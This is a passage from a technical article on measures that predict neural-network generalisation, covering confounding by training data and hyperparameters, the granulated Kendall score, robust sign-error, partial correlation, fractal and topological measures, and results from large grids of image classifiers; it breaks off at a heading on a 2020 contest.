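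Aubry and colleagues compared coupling with size, depth and width, which all describe the architecture. They left the amount of training data out of this comparison, although in their table of models it ranges from 54 billion tokens for the smallest Phi model to 15 trillion for Llama-3, a factor of almost 280. They plot the number of tokens against the score in the appendix, but don't analyse tokens and coupling together.

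The number of training tokens alone does not predict the scores well. OLMo 1B was trained on 3 trillion tokens and scored 36.8, while MPT 7B was trained on 1 trillion and scored 56.8. The number of tokens multiplied by the number of parameters is a better predictor, because this product is roughly proportional to the computation used in training. Across the two dozen base models for which the table lists both numbers, a linear fit of the score to the logarithm of the product has an R-squared of about 0.4. The R-squared is about 0.7 without the three Phi models, which Microsoft trained on small amounts of textbook-like text.

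So a crude estimate of computation comes fairly close to coupling in predicting scores, except for models with unusual training data. A predictor that also took data quality into account might well match coupling. Coupling may still contain information that computation does not. Fitting the scores to size, tokens and coupling together would show whether coupling improves on the prediction from size and tokens alone.

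Another option is to compare models that share their training data. The table has five Pythia models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, all trained on 0.3 trillion tokens. But their scores lie between 32.8 and 39.3, and the 12-billion version scores slightly lower than the 6.9-billion one. Five models with such similar scores could provide little evidence for or against a correlation.

Aubry and colleagues measured coupling on questions from the same benchmarks that produce the scores. If those questions or close variants were in a model's training data, this might both raise its score and make its blocks handle these prompts in a more regular way. Measuring coupling on text absent from the training data would remove this problem.

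To save memory, the team calculated Jacobians using rounded weights for the models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Rounding probably has little effect on the main singular vectors, but it is one more thing that varies with model size.

### How many independent models?

The p-value of one in a billion is valid only if each model is independent evidence. Models from one developer usually share an architecture, a training method and much of their data, so they are closer to repeated measurements of the same thing. The base models in the comparison fall into about ten families, including four sizes of GPT-2, four of Pythia and three of Llama-2.

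Aubry and colleagues saw signs of this when they tried prompts that ask the model to reason step by step. The effect on coupling varied, and coupling fell in Phi-2, for example, but rose marginally in Phi-1.5. They attribute the differences between models, and the similarities within families, to the developers' training methods and data.

If the fit contained only ten independent points, an R-squared of 0.8 would have a p-value of about 0.0005. That is half a million times larger than the reported value, but chance would still be an unlikely explanation. The family structure creates a more serious problem, because a developer's choices can affect both coupling and score in all of its models. Adding more models from the same families would lower the p-value without solving this problem.

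### Vision Transformers

Training many large language models costs too much for most research teams, so Aubry and colleagues used small vision Transformers, which apply the same architecture to images. They trained three on CIFAR-10 for 600 passes through the data, with the same weight decay but different stochastic depth rates (0.025, 0.05 and 0.075). The R-squared between coupling and accuracy was 0.93.

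This is higher than the figure for language models, but the fit uses checkpoints from the three runs, so training time could produce the correlation, as in Pythia. Comparing only the finished networks would avoid this problem, but three points are too few for a meaningful correlation.

In a larger, better-controlled experiment, Aubry and colleagues trained 64 vision Transformers with the same architecture, combining different stochastic depth rates with eight values of weight decay from 0.005 to 0.2. Architecture and training data can't explain differences between these networks. Higher stochastic depth rates led to stronger coupling, as in the ResNets. Among networks with the same rate, coupling correlated with accuracy.

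Once the rate is fixed, though, weight decay is the setting that still varies. It strengthened alignment in Li and Papyan's ResNets, and developers use it because it can improve generalisation. It could therefore explain the correlation, as training time could in the three runs.

The effect of stochastic depth is potentially more informative, because the team changed a setting and coupling went up. If coupling improves accuracy, networks with a higher skipping rate should be more accurate, at least until skipping too many blocks interferes with learning. But the appendix plots the rate only against coupling, not against accuracy. Even a gain in accuracy would be ambiguous, since stochastic depth may reduce overfitting in other ways. A cleaner experiment would add a penalty for mis-coupling to the training loss, change nothing else, and test whether accuracy on new data rises. Aubry and colleagues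 propose developing methods to strengthen coupling, but they did not train any language model to be more coupled.

### Later work

No independent replication of the correlation with benchmark scores appears to have been published by late 2026. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026), which cites the coupling paper, analyses the full Jacobians of language models, on the grounds that earlier work had relied on single-number summaries or approximations.

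Alignment between the weights of neighbouring layers behaves less consistently than alignment between their Jacobians. *Common Origins, Divergent Destinations* follows six language models from four families through training. Early on, the main directions of neighbouring layers' weights lined up in all the families, starting near the output and spreading back towards the input. Whether the alignment lasted depended on the activation function, the nonlinear step inside each block. Models with the older GELU function (Pythia and BLOOM) kept it, while models with SwiGLU, which multiplies two signals together (OLMo-2 and TinyLlama), gradually lost it.

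This is hard to reconcile with the simple view that better models have more similar layers. Among the models that Aubry and colleagues compared, GPT-2 and Pythia use GELU and have some of the lowest benchmark scores, while the Llama and Qwen models use SwiGLU and have some of the highest. If alignment of the weights determined coupling, coupling should correlate with benchmark scores less strongly than they found, or even negatively.

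The two results can both be right, because a block's Jacobian depends on the text it is processing as well as on its weights, so blocks can act in similar directions without having similar weights. In that case, the coupling result is not evidence about whether the weights should be aligned. The activation function is another possible confounder, since many developers adopted SwiGLU in the same years that they moved to much larger training sets.

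## How can a measure's correlation be separated from the effect of hyperparameters?

Researchers who train their own networks can rule out some of the confounders that affect comparisons of public language models. They choose a few values for each hyperparameter, train a network for every combination, and compare networks that share most of their settings. The conclusions they can draw depend on which networks they compare and how they combine the results.

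### Right overall, wrong at every depth

Here is an invented grid of six networks, with two depths and three learning rates:

| Depth | Learning rate | Measure | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Low | 10 | 30 |
| 2 | Medium | 11 | 28 |
| 2 | High | 12 | 26 |
| 8 | Low | 1 | 20 |
| 8 | Medium | 2 | 18 |
| 8 | High | 3 | 16 |

The six networks form 15 pairs. Nine pairs consist of a shallow and a deep network, and each time the shallow one has both the higher measure and the larger gap. The other six pairs have equal depth, and in all of them the order is wrong, because a higher learning rate raises the measure but shrinks the gap. So

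tau = (9 − 6) / 15 = 0.2

A straight line fitted to the six points has an R-squared of 0.77, close to the 0.8 that Aubry and colleagues report for coupling and benchmark scores. But using this measure to choose a learning rate would select the worst one at each depth.

This is Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship in the combined data disappears or reverses within each group. Depth is the confounder here. The overall tau also depends on the design of the grid. If the grid had ten learning rates at each depth and the pattern stayed the same, a larger share of pairs would have equal depth and tau would fall to 0.05, even though the measure would be no better or worse.

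### One hyperparameter at a time

Jiang and colleagues proposed the granulated Kendall score to deal with this. For each hyperparameter i, they sort the networks into groups that differ only in i, calculate tau within each group, and average over the groups:

ψ_i = (1/m_i) × sum of tau over all m_i groups

Ψ = (ψ_1 + … + ψ_n) / n

Here m_i is the number of combinations of the other hyperparameters, n is the number of hyperparameters, and Ψ is the granulated score. In the invented grid, tau is 1 when only depth varies and −1 when only learning rate varies, so Ψ is 0.

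Their grid had seven hyperparameters with three values each, which makes 3⁷ = 2,187 networks, all trained on CIFAR-10. Each ψ_i is therefore an average over 729 groups of three. To illustrate the benefit, they consider a hypothetical measure that reflects a network's depth perfectly but is random among networks of equal depth. Because two thirds of all pairs of their networks differ in depth, this measure would have an overall tau of 0.362, higher than most of the real measures they tested. Its granulated score would be only 0.11, because it is useful along just one of the seven hyperparameters.

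Like Novak and colleagues' paired comparisons, though, the granulated score cannot rule out confounding by the hyperparameter that varies within a group. Another of Jiang and colleagues' comparisons shows how much this can matter. For each hyperparameter, they wrote down the order that practitioners would expect, such as "more dropout, smaller gap", and scored it like a measure. The expected order scored 0.97 along dropout, 0.91 along depth and 0.73 along learning rate, but slightly below zero for the choice of optimiser, and it averaged 0.59 over all seven hyperparameters. An index that added up these rules of thumb, without using the trained weights, would therefore have a higher granulated score than any measure in the study.

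### Equal training loss and the noisy oracle

Networks can also differ in how far their training has progressed. Jiang and colleagues noticed that if every network trains for the same number of steps, some fit the training data more closely than others, and the training loss alone then predicts the generalisation gap well. A structural measure could correlate with the gap only because it reflects the loss. They therefore trained the networks to a cross-entropy loss of 0.01 and discarded the fewer than 5% that never reached it.

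This control is good but not perfect. The loss was estimated from 100 random batches, because calculating it on the full training set at every check would have taken too long. The small differences in loss that remained correlated with the generalisation gap (tau = 0.15). Data augmentation also had to be left out, because many networks trained with it could not reach the threshold.

To judge what counts as a good score, they used a noisy oracle. This is an artificial measure that equals the true gap plus random noise:

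oracle = gap + normal noise with standard deviation ε

| Noise ε | Overall tau | Granulated score | Along depth | Along width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| 5 points | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.20 |

Even estimates of every generalisation gap accurate to within about two points would score only 0.36 along width, because changing the width hardly changed the gap. For a real measure, a score of 0.3 is therefore good along width but poor along depth.

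### Conditional mutual information

A hyperparameter could lower a measure, which in turn shrinks the gap, or it could do both separately. Jiang and colleagues tried to tell these possibilities apart by asking whether the measure still carries information about the gap once the hyperparameters are known. For each pair of networks, they record two signs. V_μ is +1 if the first network has the higher measure and −1 if it has the lower one, and V_g is the same for the gap. They then sort the pairs by the networks' settings, U, for a chosen set S of hyperparameters, and calculate

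I = Σ_U p(U) Σ p(V_μ, V_g | U) log [ p(V_μ, V_g | U) / ( p(V_μ | U) p(V_g | U) ) ]

where the inner sum runs over the four combinations of signs. This is the conditional mutual information. If the two signs are unrelated within every group, the fraction inside the logarithm is always 1 and I is zero. The largest possible value is the uncertainty about V_g itself,

H = −Σ_U p(U) Σ p(V_g | U) log p(V_g | U)

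so they divide by it. The final score is the lowest value of the ratio over all sets of at most two hyperparameters:

K = min I / H, over all S with |S| ≤ 2

*On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (Mouton, 2024) gives an example in which the hyperparameters are learning rate, batch size and optimiser. If S, the set of hyperparameters held constant, contains learning rate and batch size, one group consists of the networks with a learning rate of 0.01 and a batch size of 64, which differ only in their optimiser. Because the score is the minimum over the choices of S, a measure gets a high score only if it remains informative whichever one or two hyperparameters are held constant.

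Scores on this scale look low even when the two signs agree in most pairs. If each sign is equally common, the ratio is only 0.03 at 60% agreement and 0.12 at 70% agreement, which corresponds to a tau of 0.4. The noisy oracle with an ε of five points has a K of 0.05.

The test also doesn't distinguish positive from negative correlation. In the invented grid, the measure always ranks networks of equal depth in the wrong order, but that order still determines the order of their gaps exactly, so the ratio is 1. This happened with real measures too. A bound built from the layers' spectral norms had the highest K of the main norm-based measures, even though it correlated negatively with the gap.

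A deeper problem with the limit of two hyperparameters is that if three or more act as confounders, holding two constant leaves the others free to produce a correlation (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020, *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*). Holding all seven constant wouldn't solve this, because no differences in settings would remain and both I and H would be zero. A high K therefore doesn't establish that a measure affects generalisation. Jiang and colleagues also assume that hyperparameters influence generalisation only through some measurable property of the network, and they describe the granulated score as only a small step towards identifying causes.

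### Judging a measure by its worst case

Dziugaite and colleagues also object to averaging a measure's results across comparisons. They argue that a theory should be judged by its worst predictions, and that evaluations should look for failures. Suppose a measure predicts the right direction in 95 out of 100 comparisons and fails in the other five, which all involve very wide networks. Its average is high, but it does not explain generalisation in very wide networks.

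They compare two settings that differ in one hyperparameter, such as depth 3 and depth 4 with everything else the same. They call each such pair an environment. For each setting they train ten networks from different random seeds (the numbers that determine the starting weights and the order of the training images), which gives 100 pairs of networks per environment. With C for the measure and G for the gap,

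sign-error = ½ × average of [ 1 − sgn(G′ − G) · sgn(C′ − C) ]

The sign-error is the share of pairs in which the measure changes in the wrong direction. It is 0 for a perfect measure, 0.5 for a coin flip and 1 for a measure that always changes in the wrong direction. Without ties, it equals (1 − tau)/2. The robust sign-error is the highest sign-error in any environment. It is 1 for the invented measure, which always changes in the wrong direction when the learning rate changes.

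Some differences between gaps are just noise from the finite test set, and no measure should lose points for failing to predict noise. For a difference of 2ε between two gaps measured on m test images, the probability that the observed order is the true one is at least

χ = (1 − 2e^(−2mε²))²

Dziugaite and colleagues drop pairs with a χ of 0.5 or less and give the rest a weight proportional to χ − 0.5. With their 10,000 test images, this removes pairs that differ by less than about two percentage points and gives pairs that differ by three points more than 90% of the full weight. They also drop any environment with too few useful pairs left, which left only 328 of the 4,000 environments that varied the width. The filter lowered the average sign-error of many measures but did not noticeably change the worst cases.

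*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* applied the method to 24 measures and about 10,000 networks, varying the learning rate, depth, width, amount of training data and dataset (CIFAR-10 or SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers). Every measure had a robust sign-error of 1. Another analysis of the same networks used broader environments, such as all changes from depth 2 to depth 3 regardless of the other settings. The worst sign-errors of some measures then fell far below 1, because successes under some settings offset failures under others.

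A measure can have a worst case of 1 whether it fails in one environment or in all of them, and that score becomes harder to avoid as a study adds environments. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore also report the average and the 90th percentile, and they look at where the failures occur, which is more useful than a single score for finding the cause. On SVHN, for example, they examined a PAC-Bayes measure, which comes from bounds that compare the trained weights, with noise added, to a distribution fixed before training. The measure's failures when depth changed came from ten environments, all with very wide networks, low learning rates and only 6,250 training images.

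The method can't assess gap differences of less than two points, which may still matter to someone choosing between good models. As with the granulated score, the hyperparameter that differs between the two networks may change both the measure and the gap. Dziugaite and colleagues say they do not claim to identify causal relationships.

### Partial correlation and fractal dimension

Partial correlation addresses the hyperparameter that varies. For a measure x, a gap y and a learning rate z, researchers fit x to z and y to z, and then correlate what the two fits leave unexplained. For straight-line fits this gives

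r_xy·z = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √[ (1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²) ]

Suppose the correlation between the measure and the gap is 0.72, and the learning rate has a correlation of −0.8 with the measure and −0.9 with the gap. The product of the last two correlations is also 0.72, so the partial correlation between the measure and the gap, controlling for the learning rate, is zero, and the learning rate can account for the whole relationship.

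In *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization*, Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues (2024) applied this to measures taken from the path of the weights during training. After the training loss levels off, the weights keep moving around a good solution. Recording them at 5,000 successive steps gives a cloud of points, whose fractal dimension describes how thoroughly the points fill the space around them.

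To estimate the dimension, researchers draw n points from the cloud and connect them with the shortest possible tree of straight lines. If the points lie along a curve, adding more of them hardly changes the tree's total length. If they fill a flat area, the length grows like √n. In general it grows like n^m with m = 1 − 1/dimension, so

dimension = 1 / (1 − m)

Researchers call this the persistent-homology dimension, after the branch of topology it comes from. One version uses the ordinary (Euclidean) distance between two sets of weights. The other uses the average difference between their losses on the training examples. The theory behind both offers a bound: with probability at least 1 − ζ, and up to constants, the largest gap along the path is at most

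√[ (dimension + information term + log(1/ζ)) / number of training examples ]

The information term describes how strongly the path depends on the particular training data. If that term doesn't dominate, a lower dimension should go with a smaller generalisation gap.

Tan and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment with six learning rates and six batch sizes. They trained fully connected networks with five and seven layers on MNIST and on a set of Californian house prices, ten times per setting, and the convolutional network AlexNet on CIFAR-10. These are the rank correlations with the gap (Spearman's coefficient, which is Pearson's coefficient calculated on ranks):

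| Network and data | Euclidean dimension | Loss-based dimension | Learning rate / batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, house prices | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| 7 layers, house prices | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| 5 layers, MNIST | 0.67 | 0.77 | −0.95 |
| 7 layers, MNIST | 0.78 | 0.88 | −0.98 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | −0.31 | −0.98 |

The results support the theory, except for the loss-based dimension on CIFAR-10, where the earlier study had found a positive correlation. But for the image classifiers, the ratio of learning rate to batch size predicts the generalisation gap better than either dimension, and anyone can calculate it before training starts.

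Tan and colleagues then calculated partial correlations that allow for the learning rate, separately for each batch size. Four of the eight combinations of network and measure show how much the results vary:

| Network, data and measure | All runs | Allowing for learning rate, from smallest batch size to largest |
|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, MNIST, Euclidean | 0.67 | 0.63, −0.08, 0.17, 0.00, 0.22, 0.08 |
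| 7 layers, MNIST, loss-based | 0.88 | 0.82, 0.79, 0.69, 0.50, 0.45, 0.30 |
| 5 layers, house prices, Euclidean | 0.71 | 0.10, −0.03, −0.41, −0.31, −0.04, −0.05 |
| 7 layers, house prices, loss-based | 0.67 | 0.37, −0.02, −0.73, −0.18, −0.70, −0.82 |

In the first row, the correlation almost disappears at every batch size except the smallest. The same measure had a granulated score of 0.73 on these networks, so a measure can have a high granulated score even when the learning rate confounds its correlation. In the second row, the correlation weakens but remains statistically significant throughout.

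The last row shows Simpson's paradox in real data. Across all runs, a higher dimension goes with a larger gap, but after allowing for the learning rate, it goes with a clearly smaller gap at three of the six batch sizes. Tan and colleagues suggest that the loss-based dimension may be the better measure, because its correlation disappears less often after this adjustment. On the house-price data, however, most of the correlations that remain have the opposite sign to the one the theory predicts.

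They also ran a version of the conditional mutual information test, comparing the real data with data shuffled among networks with identical settings. The link between dimension and gap was not significant in 20 of 24 tests on MNIST, but it was significant in 20 of 24 on the house prices. This test, too, cannot distinguish a positive link from a negative one. The MNIST results partly disagree with the partial correlations in the second row, perhaps because a simple fit to the learning rate doesn't remove all of its effect.

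A measure can matter even when these tests give a null result. If a higher learning rate shrinks the generalisation gap by lowering the dimension, then controlling for the learning rate removes most of the real effect. Only the differences between random seeds remain, and errors in estimating the dimension can hide them. Tan and colleagues treat non-significant results as evidence that the relationship is not directly causal, which is a stronger conclusion than ten runs per setting can support.

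Their other experiments are harder to dismiss. They first trained networks on random labels and then on the true ones, which produces networks that fit the data but generalise poorly. For one type of network on MNIST and another on CIFAR-10, both dimensions were lower in these networks than in normally trained ones. For AlexNet they were higher, as the theory predicts. When the team varied the width of a convolutional network, neither dimension followed the generalisation gap, and the Euclidean one instead followed the double-descent curve of the test accuracy.

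### The topological reply

Andreeva, Dupuis and colleagues (2024), in *Topological Generalization Bounds for Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimization Algorithms*, reply that these conclusions rest on limited experiments. They also acknowledge that the older theoretical bounds don't strictly apply to real training, because it takes a finite number of steps and any finite set of points has a fractal dimension of zero.

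They replace the dimension with quantities that make sense for finite sets, and prove bounds for them that still include an information term. One is simply the total length of the tree. Another, positive magnitude, is roughly the number of distinct points at a chosen scale s. To calculate it, they find a weight β for each point such that, for every point a,

Σ_b e^(−s · distance(a, b)) β(b) = 1

and add up the positive weights. For two points at distance d, the result is 2/(1 + e^(−sd)), which is close to 1 if they almost coincide and close to 2 if they are far apart.

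They tested these measures on vision Transformers and on networks for graph-structured data, again with six learning rates and six batch sizes. For a vision Transformer on CIFAR-10, with loss-based distances, they report:

| Measure | Along learning rate | Along batch size | Granulated score | Overall tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent-homology dimension | 0.93 | −0.67 | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| Tree length | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
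| Positive magnitude | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

The dimension, the older measure, has a fairly good overall tau but usually ranks networks in the wrong order when only the batch size changes. The newer measures, which include tree length, don't have this problem. They had a similar advantage on the graph networks, where tree length had granulated scores of 0.70 and 0.72, compared with −0.27 and 0.11 for the dimension.

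This is an improvement, but it doesn't answer the objection about learning rate. Andreeva and colleagues rely on tau and the granulated score, and neither removes the effect of the hyperparameter that varies. Learning rate may affect tree length more than it affected the dimension. A higher learning rate means longer steps. If all distances become ten times larger, the tree becomes ten times longer while the dimension stays the same. A score of 0.95 along learning rate could therefore mean that tree length largely reflects the learning rate. Partial correlations for the new measures, computed on the same networks, would help settle this.

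Later work has done more to extend this approach than to test it for confounding. *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that tree length and positive magnitude also correlate well with the generalisation gap in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026) presents the two measures as a refinement of fractal dimensions, which it says largely fail to capture the internal structure of the path. In *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026), Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues propose a different dimension, calculated from how quickly small differences in the weights grow or shrink from one training step to the next. An unrelated fractal measure, described in *Fractal Dimension Generalization Measure* (2020), compares the complexity of the boundary between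 a classifier's classes with that of the data. Its developers entered it in a public contest for predicting generalisation, but concede in the paper that it could not compete with the best entries.

### Models that form no grid

Most of these methods are impractical for large language models. A granulated score needs groups of models that differ in exactly one setting, but even within a family such as Pythia, the larger models are usually both deeper and wider. The sign-error method also needs repeated runs with different random seeds, and hardly anyone trains a large model ten times. Each added hyperparameter also multiplies the number of networks to train. An eighth one with three values would increase Jiang and colleagues' grid from 2,187 networks to 6,561.

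Partial correlation doesn't need a grid, so it is the most realistic way to control for model size and number of training tokens when correlating coupling with benchmark scores. But it can only control for factors that developers disclose and that can be quantified, which excludes most of what makes one training set better than another.

Model family could serve as a rough proxy for the missing factors. With about 25 models from ten families, controlling for family takes nine variables, and adding size and tokens brings the total to eleven. A partial correlation would then have to exceed about 0.53 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. This test could detect a strong link between coupling and scores within families, but it would probably miss a moderate one.

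## Which measures held up when thousands of networks were compared?

Small image classifiers take little enough compute to train by the thousand, and two teams have used grids of them to compare dozens of measures. Jiang and colleagues found that a form of sharpness ranked networks best, while a well-known bound built from spectral norms ranked most pairs of networks in the wrong order. Dziugaite and colleagues found no measure that worked in all settings. In a public contest in 2020, the winning measure did well on some sets of networks and failed on others.

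### Five measures

Jiang and colleagues computed more than 40 measures for each network. The five described here cover the main families and most of the range of results. The simplest is the parameter count.

The spectral bound comes from a theorem that limits the generalisation gap. A layer's spectral norm ‖W‖₂ is its largest singular value, the most by which the layer can amplify any input. Its Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F gives the overall size of its weights. For a network with d layers, the main part of the bound is

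( ‖W₁‖₂² × … × ‖W_d‖₂² ) × Σ_i ( ‖W_i‖_F² / ‖W_i‖₂² ) / γ²

Here γ is the output margin that 90% of the training images exceed. An image's margin is the logit of its correct class minus the highest other logit. The bound is low if the layers amplify little and the network classifies nearly all training images correctly by a large margin.

The path norm is the sum of a network's outputs when every weight is squared and every input is set to one. This equals the sum, over all paths from input to output, of the product of each path's squared weights. For example, a path with weights 2 and 3 contributes 4 × 9 = 36.

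Final gradient noise is the variance of the loss gradient across training images at the end of training. The gradient for one image is the direction of weight change that raises the loss on that image fastest. The noise is low if different images have similar gradients.

To compute magnitude-aware sharpness, researchers change each weight by at most a fraction α of its own size, choosing the combination of changes that increases the training error most. They find the largest α at which the training error is still no more than 10%, and the measure is 1/α². A network that tolerates changes of up to 10% has a sharpness of 100, and one that tolerates only 5% has a sharpness of 400.

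### Results on CIFAR-10 and SVHN

These are the scores for the 2,187 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and for a second grid trained on SVHN, the house-number images:

| Measure | Tau, CIFAR-10 | Granulated, CIFAR-10 | Tau, SVHN | Granulated, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.434 | −0.616 | −0.329 |
| Parameter count | −0.175 | −0.154 | −0.193 | −0.150 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.563 | 0.294 |
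| Final gradient noise | 0.311 | 0.292 | 0.059 | 0.131 |
| Magnitude-aware sharpness | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.568 | 0.517 |

On CIFAR-10, magnitude-aware sharpness ordered about 74% of all network pairs correctly, and the spectral bound ordered about 77% incorrectly. Reversing the spectral bound's ranking would therefore give it the best overall tau in the table. But the theory behind the bound predicts that lower values go with smaller generalisation gaps, so this result counts against the theory. Much of the reversed ranking's accuracy would also come from depth, since the bound's normalised mutual information with the gap fell from 0.22 across all networks to 0.08 after conditioning on depth.

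Magnitude-aware sharpness had a slightly higher granulated score than the noisy oracle with a two-point error, which scored 0.487, but its overall tau was much lower than the oracle's 0.714. A two-point error often reverses the order of two similar networks but rarely that of two very different ones, so the oracle is least accurate in the comparisons between similar networks that the granulated score uses.

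To see how much chance mattered, the team trained the CIFAR-10 grid five times. The overall tau had a standard deviation below 0.01 for all structural measures except those based on gradient noise. Final gradient noise averaged a tau of 0.25 and a granulated score of 0.22, both lower than in the main run. Because it also scored low on SVHN, it is the least dependable of the three measures with positive scores.

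The ranking of the measures also depends on when training stops. When the team stopped at a loss of 0.1 instead of 0.01, the granulated score of magnitude-aware sharpness fell to 0.26, below the path norm's 0.35. This may be because a network at the higher loss already misclassifies some training images, which uses up part of the 10% allowance in the definition of sharpness.

### Dropout, depth and the form of the measure

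The averages hide large differences between hyperparameters. These are the scores on CIFAR-10 when only one of them changes:

| Measure | Dropout | Learning rate | Depth | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound | −0.76 | −0.67 | −0.91 | −0.24 |
| Distance from initialisation | −0.83 | −0.72 | 0.53 | −0.17 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | −0.20 | 0.54 | −0.91 | −0.10 |
| Path norm | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.18 |
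| Final gradient noise | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Magnitude-aware sharpness | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.27 |

Much of the path norm's correlation with generalisation comes from changes in depth. Its average correlation across the other six hyperparameters is only 0.21, compared with 0.32 for final gradient noise and 0.46 for magnitude-aware sharpness.

Dropout is the hardest case for norm-based measures. More dropout nearly always shrank the generalisation gap, but it also moved the weights further from their starting values and raised the spectral norms. Jiang and colleagues call this unexpected, because larger norms should mean more capacity and more overfitting. They suspected that weight decay might explain the result for distance, but distance still correlated negatively with the gap among networks trained without weight decay.

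Another possible explanation is that the dropout that reduces overfitting also increases distance, because it lengthens training. Networks with more dropout nearly always needed more steps to bring their loss down to 0.1, and weights that take more steps can move further. In that case, the correlation between distance and the gap would not show whether distance itself is harmful.

Depth shows how much a score can depend on the form of a measure. Besides the product of the squared Frobenius norms, the team tested a rebalanced version:

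d × ( ‖W₁‖_F² × … × ‖W_d‖_F² )^(1/d)

Both versions give the same order among networks of equal depth, because d is constant and taking a root preserves order. They can disagree when depths differ. Suppose each layer of a four-layer network has a squared norm of 10, and each layer of an eight-layer network has a squared norm of 4. The product rises from 10,000 to 65,536, while the rebalanced version falls from 40 to 32.

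Deeper networks in this grid usually had smaller gaps, so rebalancing changed the score along depth from −0.91 to 0.91 and the overall tau from −0.30 to 0.42. The granulated score rose from 0.12 to 0.38, higher than the path norm's. The spectral bound's poor results therefore don't show that the size of the weights carries no information about the gap. But ranking the networks by depth alone would also score 0.91 along depth, so rebalancing did not help explain why deep networks generalise.

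The same problem affects the theory behind magnitude-aware sharpness. A PAC-Bayes bound that contains α had an overall tau of −0.16, compared with 0.48 for 1/α² alone. The bound adds up a term for every weight, so it grows with the size of the network, and it had the same scores as the parameter count when depth or width was varied. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why 1/α², which is only one ingredient of the bound, predicted the gap best.

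The study also included the input-gradient norm, which is related to the Jacobian norm and measures how much the loss changes when the pixels change slightly. Over the five repeats on CIFAR-10, its tau averaged 0.38 and its granulated score averaged 0.34. The link between low sensitivity and a small generalisation gap therefore held in a controlled grid, but not when only the learning rate varied, where the score was 0.05 on CIFAR-10 and −0.23 on SVHN.

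### Looking for failures

Dziugaite and colleagues compared 24 of these measures, slightly modified, on more than 1.6 million pairs of networks. Every measure failed completely in at least one environment, but how often they failed depended strongly on which setting changed.

Most measures correctly predicted the effect of training-set size, which ranged from 6,250 to 50,000 images. More data generally shrinks the generalisation gap. Part of this success follows from how the measures were defined, because the team divided each one by the square root of the number of training images, as most bounds do. With eight times as many images, the modified parameter count falls by a factor of 2.8 even though the network has the same number of weights.

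A measure can still fail this test if its other terms grow faster than the square root. Some Frobenius-norm measures failed this way, mostly in shallow, narrow networks, rising with more data even though the generalisation gap had shrunk. Dziugaite and colleagues note that they might have missed these cases if they had looked only at the average sign-error, which was usually low.

The effect of depth was much harder to predict. Many measures failed in most environments. One was a PAC-Bayes version of magnitude-aware sharpness, which uses random instead of worst-case changes to the weights. Its failures came almost entirely from CIFAR-10, where no measure did much better than chance on average when depth changed. On SVHN, the path norm made no mistakes when depth changed. Jiang and colleagues had found several measures that predicted the effect of depth well on both datasets, so a measure's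 success depends on the particular networks as well as on the images.

Making the networks wider hardly changed the generalisation gap because they were already very large for their task. Few width environments therefore remained after the noise filter, and even in those, every measure's worst sign-error was close to 1.

The two studies agree on several points. On average, the path norm and the PAC-Bayes measures of flatness did well, and the products of spectral norms did badly. The path norm and the flatness measures also did well in a different test, in which Dziugaite and colleagues predicted the size of the gap and not just the order of two networks. They fitted one formula for each measure C:

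predicted gap = a × C + b, with a ≥ 0

The values of a and b were chosen to minimise the largest mean squared error across 1,000 combinations of settings. Many measures beat a formula that predicted the same gap for every network. This is evidence that the better measures carry information about the gap, even though each ranks some pairs wrongly.

### Why do the learning-rate results differ?

The two studies seem to conflict on learning rate. Dziugaite and colleagues report that norm-based measures outperformed the others when the learning rate changed, but they don't explain why. In the grid of Jiang and colleagues, the spectral bound and the distance from initialisation had strongly negative scores when the learning rate varied.

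Some of this disagreement arises because the category "norm-based" covers different measures. For changes in learning rate, the product of Frobenius norms scored 0.54 in the earlier study, while the sum of the layers' squared Frobenius-to-spectral ratios scored 0.74, almost as high as magnitude-aware sharpness. Both teams tested all of these measures, but the norms that did well in one study may not be the ones that did badly in the other.

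Changes to the formulas cannot explain the rest, because dividing by the training-set size or taking a logarithm doesn't alter the order of two networks trained on the same number of images. Both teams also stopped training at a loss of 0.01, although only Dziugaite and colleagues measured it on the full training set. The small differences in loss in the earlier grid scored only 0.14 when the learning rate alone varied, so they are unlikely to matter much.

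The training methods differed more:

| | Jiang and colleagues | Dziugaite and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisers | SGD with momentum, Adam, RMSProp | SGD with momentum |
| Learning rates for SGD | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| Changes during training | Two tenfold cuts in the learning rate | None |
| Dropout | In two thirds of the settings | None |
| Weight decay | In two thirds of the settings | None |
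| Pairs with almost equal gaps | Counted | Dropped |

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) updates the weights from small batches, and Adam and RMSProp also adapt the step size for each weight. The two ranges of SGD learning rates overlap only at 0.01. A high learning rate makes training noisier, as dropout does, and in the earlier grid dropout increased several norms while shrinking the generalisation gap. At the lower learning rates, this effect may be too weak to reverse the order.

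Weight decay may also help explain why the Frobenius norms predicted generalisation well when the learning rate varied, while the distance from initialisation did badly. In plain SGD, each step shrinks the weights in proportion to the learning rate times the weight-decay setting, so a higher learning rate pulls the weights more strongly towards zero.

Differences in scoring could make the studies seem to disagree more than they do. A measure that is wrong in 40% of pairs has "outperformed" one that is wrong in 60%, even though it is still often wrong. To find the cause of the disagreement, someone could train the networks of Dziugaite and colleagues at learning rates up to 0.1, with and without dropout, and score them in both ways.

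### The 2020 contest

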